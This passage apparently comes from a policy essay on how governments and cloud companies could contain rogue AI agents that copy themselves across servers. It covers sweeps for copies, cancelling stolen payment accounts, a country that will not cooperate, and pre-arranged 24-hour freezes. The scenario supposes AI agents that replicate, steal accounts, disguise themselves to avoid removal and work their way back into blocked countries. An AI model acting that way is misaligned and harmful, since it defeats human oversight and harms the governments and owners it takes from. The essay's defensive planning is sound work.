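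None of this requires an AI stronger than the rogue agents. A stronger one could find copies faster and might catch a larger share of them in each sweep, particularly if the copies kept changing how they looked. Ordinary permitted AI could also do some of that work. Hugging Face, for example, used an open model to analyse the July attack.

### When one country refuses

Now suppose C has not joined the arrangement and its government ignores the request. A and B can block traffic from the affected servers, cancel the stolen payment accounts and continue to remove copies from their own territory. The copies in C keep running and looking for ways to get back into A and B. This case is quite plausible, since the United States and China have not signed the Paris Call and have a large share of the world's AI chips.

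A country with rogue agents on its own servers would have good reason to help, even if it distrusted the country that asked. China helped against Conficker without any treaty, but blocking domain names was a small favour. Freezing a state laboratory's servers because Washington asked would be a much bigger one, and China might reasonably suspect that the real aim was to slow its research.

Governments that plan together before a crisis could have options that no country has alone, as Vermeer concluded in his RAND study. For example, a cloud company can carry out the 24-hour freeze in minutes, but nobody could negotiate it with three governments in the hours after the first alert.
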